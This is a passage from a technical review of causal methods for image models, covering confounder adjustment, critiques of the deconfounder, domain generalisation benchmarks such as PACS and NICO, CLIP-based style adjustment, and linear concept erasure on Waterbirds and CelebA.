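The full rankings look even less causal. For a man, the best retrained run gave the most weight to "key" and "brick", at about 3% each, and for a building it gave the most to "grape". The public version gave "butter knife" more than 90% of the weight for each of the ten most common objects, including the sky. Its module produced nearly the same mixture for all of them, much like the fixed vector in emotion recognition.

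A model that links men to keys can still beat a random ranking, because the score covers only the labelled objects, and their order can be partly right even if an absurd entry gets the most weight. The same few entries also got the most weight for unrelated objects, so the weights seem to reflect general tendencies more than the object in question. For example, a general tendency to rank whole objects above parts could beat chance because the workers often said that wholes cause their parts.

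### Why pictures alone leave several answers

Better training might produce more sensible rankings, but it can't remove a deeper limit. Suppose that umbrellas and puddles both tend to appear in pictures with rain. At least three causal graphs fit this pattern:

> umbrella ← rain → puddle
>
> umbrella → rain → puddle
>
> umbrella ← rain ← puddle

In all three graphs, umbrellas and puddles correlate overall but not among pictures with the same weather. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and we can't tell them apart with any amount of observational data unless we make further assumptions. We should adjust for rain in the first graph, where it is a confounder, but not in the second, where it is a mediator. Our knowledge that umbrellas don't cause rain comes from outside the pictures.

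Cornille and colleagues point out that adjusting for every concept isn't a safe alternative. For example, rain and sprinklers both make grass wet. Even if the two are unrelated overall, a picture of wet grass without rain is more likely to contain a sprinkler, so adjusting for wet grass would create a correlation between them. A dictionary of 1,600 object classes probably includes many concepts like wet grass.

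According to the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, for almost all causal models, observational data alone are not enough to answer every question about interventions. Such data can still narrow down the possible causal graphs, and Cornille and colleagues suggest that this may be how some versions of DeVLBert beat the random ranking.

### Can many causes reveal a hidden one?

The deconfounder, which the visual-grounding system borrowed, seemed to avoid this limit. Wang and Blei's *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018) claims that a variable that explains the correlations among many causes can substitute for any hidden confounders they share.

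Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, show that this doesn't follow. One of their counterexamples works with two drugs and four equally large groups of patients:

| Takes first drug | Takes second drug | Underlying health |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Good |
| No | Yes | Poor |
| Yes | No | Poor |
| Yes | Yes | Good |

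If we know only that a patient takes the first drug, we learn nothing about the second drug or the patient's health. The drugs are uncorrelated, so we would find no hidden confounder by modeling their correlations. But if we know whether the patient takes each drug, we can determine their health exactly. If we compared patients on one drug with patients on both, we would mistake the difference in health for an effect of the drugs.

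Wang and Blei (2019) had already replied to an earlier comment by the same three critics. In that reply, also titled *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, they insisted that there were "no foundational errors". Their theorems require that the substitute can be calculated from all the causes together, which becomes more plausible as the number of causes grows while the substitute stays simple. They also advised against using the method when the causes affect each other.

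After the counterexamples, Wang and Blei proposed two new assumptions. Ogburn and colleagues agreed that these are enough to control for confounding. But they pointed out that the assumptions make the substitute a fixed function of the causes, so overlap fails, as it does in visual grounding. The backdoor formula then requires outcomes for impossible combinations, such as a cause A that equals 1 while its square equals 10.

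Imai and Jiang, in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019), credit Alex D'Amour with first showing a more general problem, that the method can't determine causal effects without additional restrictions. Even with unlimited data, researchers would need further assumptions, for instance about how the causes combine to produce the outcome. They add that such restrictions may severely limit where the method applies.

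In *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders*, Raykov, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to make substitutes more reliable by keeping them simple. A flexible model can store nearly the whole set of causes in the substitute, so fixing the substitute's value leaves almost no variation in them to compare. Their method favours a few factors that each affect several causes, and they recommend avoiding comparisons where too little variation remains. In data from an Alzheimer's study, their substitutes recovered much of the adjustment provided by invasive spinal fluid measurements.

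Their guarantees still depend on assumptions about the hidden confounder that fit visual grounding poorly. The auto-encoder used in visual grounding learned to preserve as much of each phrase as possible, which works against keeping the substitute confounder simple.

### Concepts that anyone can see in the picture

The overlap condition, which requires similar features in every stratum, is especially hard to satisfy with images. Suppose apples appear in 5% of all pictures, and 10,000 pictures have features that look like an apple. Of these, 9,900 contain an apple and 100 contain something similar, such as a tomato or wax fruit.

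An ordinary prediction for these 10,000 pictures gives 99% of the weight to the ones with apples. Backdoor adjustment uses the concept's share of the whole dataset, so it gives the pictures with apples only 5%. The other 95% goes to the 100 pictures without apples, so the adjusted caption for an apple would depend almost entirely on pictures of tomatoes and wax fruit.

Better features make the problem worse, because separating apples from tomatoes perfectly would remove even those 100 pictures.

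One solution is to choose an X that doesn't reveal the concept. For the red apple, X could be a measurement of colour alone, with the type of object as the confounder. Both apples and other objects can be red or green, so the strata would overlap. Similarly, people smile in both parks and hospitals, so an emotion system could use the person alone as X and adjust for the surroundings. But this requires features that separate colour from shape, or the person from the background, and most of the systems in this literature use features that mix them together.

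### Do pictures cause their labels?

The adjustment also assumes that the features cause the label. That is reasonable for MS COCO, because its annotators wrote captions after looking at the photographs. It is less convincing for the web descriptions in Conceptual Captions. Someone who took a picture of an apple and put it online already knew what it showed, so the apple may have caused both the picture and the words:

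> picture ← apple → description

In this graph, the apple is the confounder. Editing it out of the picture afterwards would not change the description, so P(description | do(picture)) equals P(description). A perfect adjustment would therefore make the picture useless for predicting the description. Here we would want to infer the apple from the picture, which means relying on a correlation that comes from a common cause.

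Medical images can raise the same problem. If a laboratory test determines the diagnosis, the disease causes both the X-ray's appearance and the label. The right causal graph therefore depends on how people collected the labels, and can differ between datasets with similar images.

Researchers also disagree about which variables belong in the graph. *DeVLBert* describes confounders of words and image regions. Crowdworkers in the study by Cornille and colleagues judged arrows between objects in a scene, such as from a person to a shirt. Other researchers start with properties that cause the image, such as colour and shape, and treat a confounder as something that makes those properties correlate. A concept can be a confounder in one of these graphs but not in another.

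### What extra information could help

*C-Disentanglement* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) takes the last of these approaches. Its example is a fruit dataset in which colour, shape and size correlate because each type of fruit has a typical appearance. An unsupervised method that looks for statistically independent properties can't recover these three. With labels for the type of fruit, it can look for independence within each type. Among apples, for instance, colour may vary independently of shape.

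The cdVAE model compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. It uses the labels to divide the images into groups and favors numbers that are independent within each group. The model can be used with labels that describe the confounder only partly, but the theoretical guarantee requires labels that describe it completely.

To test cdVAE, the researchers trained classifiers to recognise shapes in artificial images where many of the red objects were cubes. On images without that correlation, accuracy was about 84% with cdVAE, compared with 82% with CAUSAL-REP and 81% with β-VAE, neither of which uses the labels. In a separate comparison, cdVAE matched the true properties better than another model that received labels, so how cdVAE uses the labels seems to matter.

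However, the researchers had created the correlation themselves, which made useful labels easy to choose. For real photographs of faces, they grouped the images by whether the person wore glasses, and they had no list of true properties to check the result against. Liu and colleagues leave open how to choose good labels. Their method also works only with a finite number of categories.

Data from several environments can provide a different kind of evidence about causal direction. Suppose that it rains in 20% of pictures from one town and 60% from another. In both towns, umbrellas appear in half of the rainy pictures and 5% of the dry ones. The probability of an umbrella given rain is 50% in both towns, but the probability of rain given an umbrella rises from 71% in the first to 94% in the second. The stable probability suggests that rain causes umbrellas, provided that only the weather differs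 between the towns. Image datasets rarely differ in only one way. YFCC and DataComp, for example, have different subjects, colours and image sizes.

Interventions would be more direct, but researchers can't change the weather in a street scene after it was photographed to see whether more people carry umbrellas. They can edit the picture instead, as ConBias did by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. Such an edit can show whether a model relies on the background, but not whether the background was a common cause in the process that produced the dataset.

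If the confounder can't be labelled or changed, measurements related to it, called proxies, may still help. Guo, Ogburn and Shpitser (2025), in *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification*, compare methods that use two proxies. If the hidden confounder were the kind of place where someone took a photograph, the proxies might be the photograph's map coordinates and the text around it on a web page.

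The conditions are strict. In the standard version, for example, the text can be related to the coordinates and the image features only through the kind of place. The usual conditions also require each proxy to have at least as many categories as the confounder. That might be feasible for ten kinds of place, but hardly feasible for everything common in a dataset. Guo and colleagues also note that one of the main assumptions can't generally be verified.

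### Reporting a range of answers

Without such information, researchers can ask which answers to a causal question are compatible with the data. Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation Under Unobserved Confounding*, do this for models that generate images. In one of their datasets, each picture shows a zero or a one on a green or blue background, and a hidden variable affects both the digit and the colour. They ask how often the background would be blue if someone set the digit to zero.

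About 46% of the pictures show a zero, and 61% of those are blue, so blue zeros make up 28% of the dataset. The data don't show what colour the other 54% would be if someone changed their digit to zero. If they all turned green, 28% of the pictures would be blue, and if they all turned blue, 82% would be. These limits are called Manski bounds, and the true value in this dataset, 40%, lies between them.

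By the same reasoning, the published figure of about 3% for P(shirt | do(instrument)) in DeVLBert's instrument example comes almost entirely from the choice of confounders. If 1% of captions mentioned an instrument, and 5.98% of the pictures with those captions showed a shirt, the bounds on that probability would run from 0.06% to 99.06%.

Chen and colleagues' model represents the hidden confounder as a set of clusters. They train it repeatedly, each time with a different reward for uncertainty about which cluster an image belongs to. Near the starting point, and under certain conditions, a small change in this reward shifts the causal estimate in proportion to the change, but worsens the training objective only in proportion to the change squared. Models that fit the images about equally well can therefore produce noticeably different causal estimates.

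For zeros, the true value was 40%, but four settings gave 57%, 54%, 49% and 72%. An earlier method that outputs a single answer gave about 58% each time the researchers trained it from a new random start, so its consistency was misleading.

But the four settings sometimes missed the true value too. Chen and colleagues say their method isn't guaranteed to find the full range of possible answers. They report four such sets of predictions, for two datasets and two values of the cause, and the true value lies outside the spread in two of them. The Manski bounds contain it in all four cases, but they are at least 46 percentage points wide.

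## Do models trained this way do better on unfamiliar images?

The captioning gains were on test pictures with the same mix of objects and colours as the training pictures. To find out whether an adjustment helps with unfamiliar images, researchers have to change that mix, for instance by training a model on photographs and testing it on sketches. Between 2020 and 2025, several groups did this with image classifiers. Most compared a causal method with ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average error on the training pictures.

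The causal methods scored higher on most of these tests, by anywhere from less than one percentage point to more than forty. But each method also changed something besides the adjustment, such as the network, the training images or the number of predictions averaged. An ablation, which removes one part of a method and repeats the test, gives some idea of which part helped.

### New pairings of colours and objects

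The most direct way to test for the red apple problem is to leave some pairs of colour and object out of the training data, then show them to the model. *A causal view of compositional zero-shot recognition* (Atzmon, Kreuk and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a purple cauliflower, which people recognise even if they have only seen white ones. The paper's experiments used coloured shapes and shoes.

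Their causal graph reverses the arrow from picture to words. The object and its attribute, such as a colour or a material, cause the picture, and the two correlate because of how people collected the data. Swans are white in Europe and black in Australia, for example, so a dataset photographed in Europe links "swan" with "white". Given a new picture, the model looks for the pair that would be most likely to produce it if someone set both the attribute and the object. In this graph, that probability is one that ordinary data can provide:

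> P(picture | do(attribute, object)) = P(picture | attribute, object)

The two sides are equal because nothing in the graph affects both the pair and the picture. White cauliflowers may be far more common than purple ones, but that doesn't change what a purple cauliflower looks like.

The training data contain no pictures of an unseen attribute-object pair, so the model predicts their features from the attribute and the object. It learns a typical vector for each attribute and each object, and a network that combines one of each into the features expected for a picture of that pair. For a new picture, it estimates an attribute vector and an object vector and compares the picture with every possible pair. It picks the pair with the smallest total distance, which combines the distances between the attribute vectors, between the object vectors, and between the picture's features and those expected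 for the pair.

The training also includes an independence loss, which penalises any statistical dependence between the estimated object vector and the attribute among pictures of the same object. Among pictures of cauliflowers, for example, the object vector should not depend on colour.

The first test used computer-generated pictures of three shapes in eight colours, with half of the 24 shape-colour pairs missing from training. The comparison model, label embedding, matches pictures to pairs without separate vectors for colour and shape. Its accuracy was 26% on unseen pairs and 86% on familiar ones, compared with 47% and 84% for the causal model. Atzmon and colleagues also added the independence loss to a much simpler model with one classifier for colour and one for shape. Its accuracy rose from 19% to 38% on unseen pairs and fell from 85% to 82% on familiar ones. This second comparison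 shows the effect of the loss more clearly, because the loss is the main thing that changed.

The shoe dataset, which has 33,000 photographs with labels such as "leather sandal", was harder. The ± figures are standard errors over five training runs.

| Model | Unseen pairs | Familiar pairs | Unseen pairs, if only those are allowed as answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label embedding | 15.6% ± 0.6 | 52.0% ± 1.0 | 58.1% ± 1.2 |
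| Causal model without independence loss | 22.5% ± 2.0 | 45.5% ± 3.7 | 55.3% ± 1.1 |
| Full causal model | 26.6% ± 1.6 | 39.7% ± 2.2 | 55.4% ± 0.8 |

The causal model gained 11 points on unseen pairs and dropped 12 on familiar ones. When it could answer only with unseen pairs, the independence loss made no difference. On shoes, the independence loss therefore seems mainly to make the model more likely to name a pair it has never seen, without making it better at telling new pairs apart.

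Atzmon and colleagues consider the last column less relevant because a model can't wrongly prefer familiar pairs there. That is fair, since this preference is the shortcut they want to remove. But subtracting a constant from the score of every familiar pair is a simpler way to counter it. On a measure that tries many such constants, the full model scored 23.3, the version without the loss scored 22.2, and a competing method not based on a causal argument scored 24.6.

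### New backgrounds

Backgrounds are harder to treat this way because few datasets label them. Even with labels, backdoor adjustment faces the overlap problem. In *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out that hardly any pictures show a fish in the sky. Researchers can merge backgrounds into larger groups until every animal appears in each, but a merged group may differ in more than its background. Birds photographed in the sky have their wings open, so adjusting for a group that contains the sky can also remove the wings, which help identify birds.

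Their method, CaaM, learns the groups instead. It splits the features of a picture into two branches. For each feature, the network computes a weight between 0 and 1, and the first branch receives that share of the feature while the second receives the rest. The first branch is supposed to represent the animal and the second its surroundings. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. With the pictures divided into, say, four groups, CaaM trains the first branch so that one classifier works well in all of them.
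2. It divides the pictures again, this time so that a classifier using the second branch does as unevenly as possible across the groups.

The groups serve as strata. If the second branch has learned to associate grass with sheep, the second step should separate pictures where this association holds from pictures where it fails. Relying on grass then improves the first branch's predictions less. CaaM uses only the first branch for new pictures.

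Wang and colleagues tested this training method on ten kinds of animal from NICO, a dataset that labels both the animal and its context, such as "on snow" or "in water". Each animal appeared in seven contexts during training, some very rarely, and in three more only during testing. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.6% with ResNet-18, a small standard network, and from 35.6% to 37.6% with a small transformer. The relative improvement over an ordinary attention network was larger for rare and new contexts (13%) than for common ones (10%).

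On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because standard classifiers mislabel them, training this way improved ResNet-18 from 33.7% to 38.6%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures and involves no causal argument, reached 37.7%, but on NICO it scored 41.5%, slightly below ordinary training.

A third test makes the explanation less certain. On ImageNet-9, which has nine broad categories, CaaM gained 1.2 points on ordinary test pictures and 1.4 points on a score that weights nine groups of textures equally. If CaaM mainly removed a shortcut, the second gain should be much larger than the first. But the share of the network's attention on the labelled object rose from 70% to 78%, as one would expect if the network relied less on the background.

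Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, ask whether a relation learned in one setting still holds in another, a property called transportability. They show that, under their causal graph, P(label | picture) changes when photographers start photographing birds against different backgrounds, while P(label | do(picture)) stays the same. The intervention also removes the setting's influence on the picture.

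They also prove that pictures and labels alone don't determine this stable probability. To estimate it, they assume that a picture consists of causal factors, such as a waterbird's shape, and local details, such as colour and texture, which may be spurious. The second assumption is that the causal factors depend on the labels' other causes only through the local details.

Their network takes a picture's features from a pre-trained network and a set of small patches, which show colours and textures but not the overall shape. During training, the patches come from another picture of the same class. They already provide the local clues, so the network has less need to take them from the features. For a new picture, the network combines the picture's features with patches from each of 256 random training pictures and averages the predictions. Unlike the captioning system, it runs once for each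 sampled picture. The formula for the averaged prediction looks like the front-door adjustment, with the picture's features in the mediator's place, but Mao and colleagues note that the features aren't a true mediator.

The largest gain was on coloured digits. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 99.5% on familiar colours to 8.3% on new ones, below the 10% expected from guessing. The two-input network reached 51.4% on new colours but only 82.9% on familiar ones. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 52.0% to 77.9%, while accuracy on images similar to the training set barely changed. GDRO, which requires a background label for every training image, reached a similar 76.9% on the hardest combination.

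The gains on a version of ImageNet-9 with deliberately misleading backgrounds were much smaller, between 0.4 and 3.4 points depending on the pre-trained network. The digits and Waterbirds each have a single planted shortcut that patches capture well. ImageNet-9 contains many possible shortcuts, and a background such as a street has a recognisable layout that small patches may not show.

### New drawing styles

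Tests of how models handle an unfamiliar style often use PACS, a set of 9,991 pictures in seven categories, including dogs, horses and guitars. The pictures are photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches. Researchers train a model on three of these styles, test it on the fourth, and repeat until each style has been the test style once.

*Causal Inference via Style Transfer for Out-of-distribution Generalisation* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2023) applies the front-door adjustment to this problem. The mediator is the picture's content, meaning whatever shows that it depicts a horse. The formula requires combining this content with other pictures and averaging the results. The paper combines them using style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another.

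In one version, a network turns both pictures into features. For each type of feature, the program subtracts the first picture's average and divides by its standard deviation, then applies the average and standard deviation of the second picture:

> new feature = mean₂ + spread₂ × (feature₁ − mean₁) / spread₁

Another network turns the new features back into a picture. The horse keeps its outline but takes on the colours and textures of, say, a cartoon. A second version uses the Fourier transform to represent a picture as a sum of waves, then changes the strength of each wave but keeps its position. The full method uses both versions.

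The classifier then averages its prediction for the original picture with its predictions for redrawn versions based on three training pictures. This is an ordinary average of probabilities, so it avoids the geometric-mean approximation. But it is slow. With one kind of style transfer, testing time on PACS rose from 4 to 107 seconds.

With ResNet-18, average accuracy on PACS rose from 79.5% to 86.8%. It rose from 64.2% to 66.4% on Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles, and from 73.7% to 81.3% on digits from four sources. The figures are averages of ten runs, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied.

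Redrawing the pictures with style transfer probably doesn't remove the confounder in the paper's opening example, an elephant that usually stands on grass. Style transfer may turn the grass brown, but it leaves the shape of the grass under the elephant. It is better suited to confounders such as colour and texture, which account for most of the difference between the styles in PACS.

Mao and colleagues also tested their method on sketches of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Their method raised accuracy from 27.4% to 29.5% with features from SimCLR, a network pre-trained without labels, and from 14.5% to 22.6% with a ResNet-50 pre-trained with labels. But with the ResNet-50, RSC, an earlier method that suppresses the features a network relies on most, reached 22.5% without a causal adjustment. All of these scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers had no separate pictures for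 choosing the best version of each model and reported its best score on the test pictures.

### Training on descriptions of styles

TDCRL, a newer method from *Text-Driven Causal Representation Learning for Source-Free Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025), doesn't need training pictures. It uses CLIP, a model that learned from pictures and texts on the web to give a picture and its description similar vectors. A classifier trained on the vectors of sentences can therefore also classify the vectors of pictures. TDCRL builds its confounder dictionary from such sentences.

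The dictionary's six entries are CLIP's vectors for "a object in a sketch style" and the same phrase with "cartoon", "photo", "surrealism", "minimalist" and "retro" in place of "sketch". The researchers create training examples by mixing 13 style words into 80 new styles and combining each style with every category.

A small network learns to change the style of a vector. Given the vector for a dog in some mixed style and the entry for "sketch", it should produce CLIP's vector for a dog in a sketch style. TDCRL does this for all six entries, averages the results with equal weights, and gives the average to a classifier. For a new picture, it applies the same steps to CLIP's vector for that picture. The average still depends on the picture, unlike the constant that caused problems in captioning.

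Zhou and colleagues compared TDCRL with a CLIP model that had no further training. That model picks the category whose description best matches the picture. These results are for a medium-sized version of CLIP, and the standard deviations are over five runs.

| Test | Untrained CLIP | TDCRL |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 96.0% | 97.7% ± 0.2 |
| VLCS | 83.0% | 84.6% ± 0.1 |
| Office-Home | 81.8% | 83.9% ± 0.2 |
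| DomainNet | 57.2% | 60.4% ± 0.3 |

The gains are several times larger than the variation between runs. Compared with the best earlier methods, TDCRL's average is about one point higher.

A test on PACS also gives direct evidence that the network removes style. A classifier used to identify the style from CLIP's vectors had an average error score of 0.34 before the change and 1.15 afterwards. Giving equal probability to all four styles would score 1.39, so the classifier could detect little of the style after the change.

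It's less clear that style was a confounder. TDCRL trains on every category in every style, so category and style are independent in its training data, and adjusting for style removes no correlation between them. The researchers' derivation assumes this independence. Any misleading link between dogs and photographs would have to come from CLIP itself.

VLCS helps check whether TDCRL's gains depend on differences in style, because its four parts are all collections of photographs, with no sketches or cartoons. TDCRL gained 1.6 points there, almost the same as on PACS. But PACS had much less room for improvement, and TDCRL removed about two fifths of CLIP's errors there, compared with a tenth on VLCS. The method may combine a small general improvement with some benefit specific to style.

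### How much comes from the adjustment?

In the tests of backgrounds and styles, each research group also tried its method without a step close to the causal formula.

| Method and test | Baseline | Without the causal step | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, NICO | 42.6% | 43.4% (random groups) | 46.6% |
| Mao and colleagues, Waterbirds | 52.0% | 71.6% (one prediction, no averaging) | 77.9% |
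| Nguyen and colleagues, PACS | 79.5% | 84.8% (redrawn pictures as extra training data) | 86.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues, average of four tests | 79.5% | 79.9% (no training to change styles) | 81.7% |

The random groups in CaaM are probably the most informative control, because they leave the network and its size unchanged. Learned groups scored 3.2 points higher than random ones, which suggests that the way CaaM divides the pictures matters. But the gap was only 1.9 points on a second set of NICO pictures, and without the spread over runs we can't tell how much of either gap is due to chance.

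The two-input network achieved about three quarters of its gain on Waterbirds before any averaging. That part of the gain may still be related to the causal argument, since the patches are meant to draw the local clues away from the features. On the ImageNet sketches, the network with SimCLR features scored 24.9% from one prediction, below the 27.4% of ordinary training. It beat ordinary training only after averaging, which raised its score to 29.5%.

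Mao and colleagues report that accuracy improves as the number of sampled pictures grows. This could be because averaging over the pictures removes a confounder, or because averaging many predictions often helps by partly cancelling their errors. To separate the two explanations, one could average over patches of random noise, or over different patches from the same picture.

The style-transfer results are the easiest to break down by step. Adding redrawn pictures to the training data, without any causal formula, accounts for 5.3 of the 7.3 points gained on PACS. Training on the averaged prediction added only 0.1 points, and averaging for test pictures as well added another 1.9. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the last step helps because redrawing a sketch in the style of a photograph turns an unfamiliar picture into one the classifier can handle. That would work even if style had never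 been correlated with the categories.

TDCRL's ablation keeps the same small network but doesn't train it to change styles, so the remaining gain of 1.8 points can't come from extra parameters alone. Network size still matters a great deal, because with one layer instead of three, TDCRL averaged 79.1%, slightly below untrained CLIP. The style training also gives the network more examples of CLIP's vectors, so replacing the six style words with unrelated ones, such as the names of months, would show whether the styles themselves matter.

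### How strong is ordinary training?

All these gains depend on the baseline. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with many methods designed for new domains, with the same networks and the same opportunity for tuning. Well-tuned ordinary training matched the specialised methods. Retraining ViLBERT and DeVLBert later led to much the same conclusion about pre-training.

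In the style-transfer experiments, replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised the baseline accuracy of ordinary training on PACS from 79.5% to 85.5%, a gain nearly as large as the causal method's with ResNet-18. With ResNet-50, the causal method's advantage on PACS shrank to 3.3 points, but on Office-Home it grew from 2.2 to 3.0 points, so better networks don't always reduce the benefit.

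The 79.5% also comes from an earlier publication, whereas Nguyen and colleagues tuned the settings of their own method for each dataset. When they reran two rival methods on the digits, they got 77.6% and 78.1%, compared with published scores of 81.6% and 82.5%. Details of the training can evidently change a score by four points, which is more than several of the gains from causal adjustment. The fairest figure for PACS is probably the two-point advantage over a network trained the same way on the same redrawn pictures.

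Knowing the confounder did not guarantee an improvement either. In the CaaM experiments, IRM and REx, two methods that look for features that work across groups, received context labels for the NICO images. They scored 41.5% and 41.2%, below the 42.6% of ordinary training. CaaM reached 45.8% with the same labels, so its other parts must have contributed.

Ordinary training has since improved. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) tuned choices that earlier comparisons had mostly left alone, such as how long to train and which pre-trained weights to start from, and outperformed the specialised methods they compared it with. None of the causal methods described here was compared with a baseline this strong in its published experiments, and most of those experiments used networks that were small even at the time.

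### Had CLIP already seen the test styles?

TDCRL has a different problem, because its baseline, CLIP, learned from a huge number of web pictures, which surely included cartoons, paintings and sketches. The styles in PACS are therefore new to CLIP only in the sense that it wasn't trained on that dataset. CLIP recognises 96% of the pictures in PACS, while a ResNet-50 trained on three of the styles recognises 85.5% of the pictures in the fourth.

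Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) measured how much CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles depends on having examples of those styles in its training data. OpenAI has not released that data, so they used LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures. They sorted part of it into natural photographs and renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and trained new CLIP models on the separate sets. They found that a large part of the apparent ability depended on having those examples.

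*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) divided the usual test pictures by how well the pre-trained model already matched them to the right category name. Recent methods did very well on the well-matched pictures, but all the methods tested struggled with the rest. The model had to have learned to link a picture to its category during pre-training, and having the picture in the pre-training data did not guarantee this.

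TDCRL has a further advantage on PACS, because three of its six dictionary entries ("sketch", "cartoon" and "photo") name three of the four test styles. The method isn't trained on any test pictures, but its designers supplied these style names. The same question about pre-training applies to CLIP-ICM and LanCE, which also build on CLIP.

DomainNet includes a collection of quick, rough drawings made in a few strokes, a style that CLIP seems to handle poorly. TDCRL recognised only 18.8% of them, compared with 84.4% of DomainNet's photographs and 66.3% of its more careful sketches. With the largest version of CLIP, it recognised 24.9% of the rough drawings. Zhou and colleagues don't give CLIP's score on these drawings without further training, so the adjustment may have helped a little. But removing the style from a vector can't make up for CLIP's failure to recognise the object.

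## Can the concepts be removed from the features of a trained model?

Concept erasure changes a trained model's features so that they no longer reveal a given concept. It is often simpler than TDCRL's trained network, and its basic form takes one subtraction per image, with no sum over strata.

### Subtracting a direction

Suppose that z is the list of numbers that make up an image's features, and that v is a vector of length one whose direction predicts the concept. The product z·v, which multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, measures how far z extends in that direction. Erasure subtracts this part:

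> new z = z − (z·v)v

The dot product of the new features with v is zero for every image. If the concept occupies several perpendicular directions, the program subtracts the component along each one.

In an invented dataset of 1,600 bird pictures, each picture has two features. The first is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is 1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. If we knew that only the second feature represented the background, we could choose v = (0, 1). Erasure would then set the second feature to zero and leave the first unchanged.

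In a real network nobody knows the direction, so researchers have to estimate it. An easy way is to subtract the average features of pictures of birds on land from the average features of pictures of birds on water. In this example the averages are (−0.75, −1) for land and (0.75, 1) for water, because most birds on water are waterbirds. Their difference, scaled to length one, is v = (0.6, 0.8). For a waterbird on water, z·v is 1.4, and subtracting 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) from (1, 1) leaves (0.16, −0.12).

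| Picture | Number | Features | After erasing (0, 1) | After erasing (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 700 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.16, −0.12) |
| Waterbird on land | 100 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1.12, −0.84) |
| Landbird on land | 700 | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.16, 0.12) |
| Landbird on water | 100 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1.12, 0.84) |

Removing the estimated direction removes part of the bird along with the background. The features of the common pictures become a seventh as large as those of the rare ones, so a little noise can make a classifier confuse a waterbird on water with a landbird. All the new features also lie along the direction (0.8, −0.6), which gives water a negative weight and so makes it evidence for a landbird.

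Backdoor adjustment keeps the features and reweights the strata, while erasure deletes information about the concept from the features. Erasure therefore doesn't require knowing the concept's share of the dataset or having overlap between strata. But a classifier trained on the remaining features still learns an ordinary conditional probability. For the handwritten digits, after erasing position, the classifier would give a circle a 0.80 probability of being a zero, compared with 0.64 under backdoor adjustment.

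The subtraction also works the same way whether or not the concept is a confounder, so it would delete "apple" even from a model that has to recognise apples.

### Removing the bird along with the background

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, tested whether this happens in real networks. They examined three earlier linear methods:

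- INLP (2020) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, subtracts the direction it used, and repeats until prediction fails.
- RLACE (2022) trains a projection that prevents a linear classifier from predicting the concept.
- LEACE (2023) calculates a change to the features that provably stops every linear classifier from predicting the concept's labels.

All three methods use only the concept's labels. If cows usually stand on grass, a classifier can predict grass from a cow's horns, and the methods then remove information about the horns too.

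Joint subspace estimation (JSE) uses labels for both the concept and the task to train a linear classifier for each, and requires the two classifiers' directions to be at right angles. It repeatedly sets aside directions that predict the task before choosing one to erase. It treats a direction as part of the concept only if the direction predicts the concept better than always guessing the more common label would, and better than it predicts the task.

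Holstege and colleagues varied how strongly the task label and the concept were correlated in training, and tested on data without the correlation. The table gives accuracy for the combination of label and concept where it was lowest, when 90% of the training examples followed the correlation. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair and the concept was the person's sex. In MultiNLI, a text dataset, the task was to detect contradictions and the concept was a "!!" at the end of a sentence.

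| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
| INLP | 71.8% | 57.4% | 48.1% |
| RLACE | 57.4% | 57.2% | 61.2% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| JSE | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |

Without a correlation in training, all five scored between 87% and 88% on Waterbirds, so the correlation makes erasure harmful. LEACE also reversed the usual pattern, as in the invented example, scoring 61% and 79% on the two common pairings of bird and background but 91% and 95% on the rare ones.

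JSE lowers accuracy on familiar pictures. On the common pairings it scored 92% and 89%, compared with 98% and 92% for ordinary training. If both kinds of bird were equally common and 90% matched their background, as in training, overall accuracy would be about 90% with JSE, 93% with ordinary training and 72% with LEACE.

On MultiNLI, LEACE did better than JSE. Holstege and colleagues suspect that the task and the concept overlap in the language model's features, which would conflict with JSE's assumption that the task and concept directions are at right angles.

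Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, found that erasing the background from a network's features was difficult even when they knew which pixels in the Waterbirds images showed the bird. They measured whether each number in the features depended more on the bird or on the background. Keeping only the 100 most bird-related of ResNet-50's 2,048 numbers raised accuracy on the worst group from 60.2% to 67.7%. With DINOv2, keeping the most bird-related numbers made the results worse, probably because most of its numbers depend on both.

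They then trained a linear network to divide the features into parts for the bird, the background and everything else. A classifier that used the bird part reached 78.7%, and keeping only that part's 20 main directions raised this to 81.7%. Training on pictures without the correlation gave about 83%. However, they trained the linear network on a rebalanced dataset, with all four combinations of bird and background equally represented. Comparing the result with an ordinary classifier trained on the same rebalanced pictures would show how much the separation contributed.

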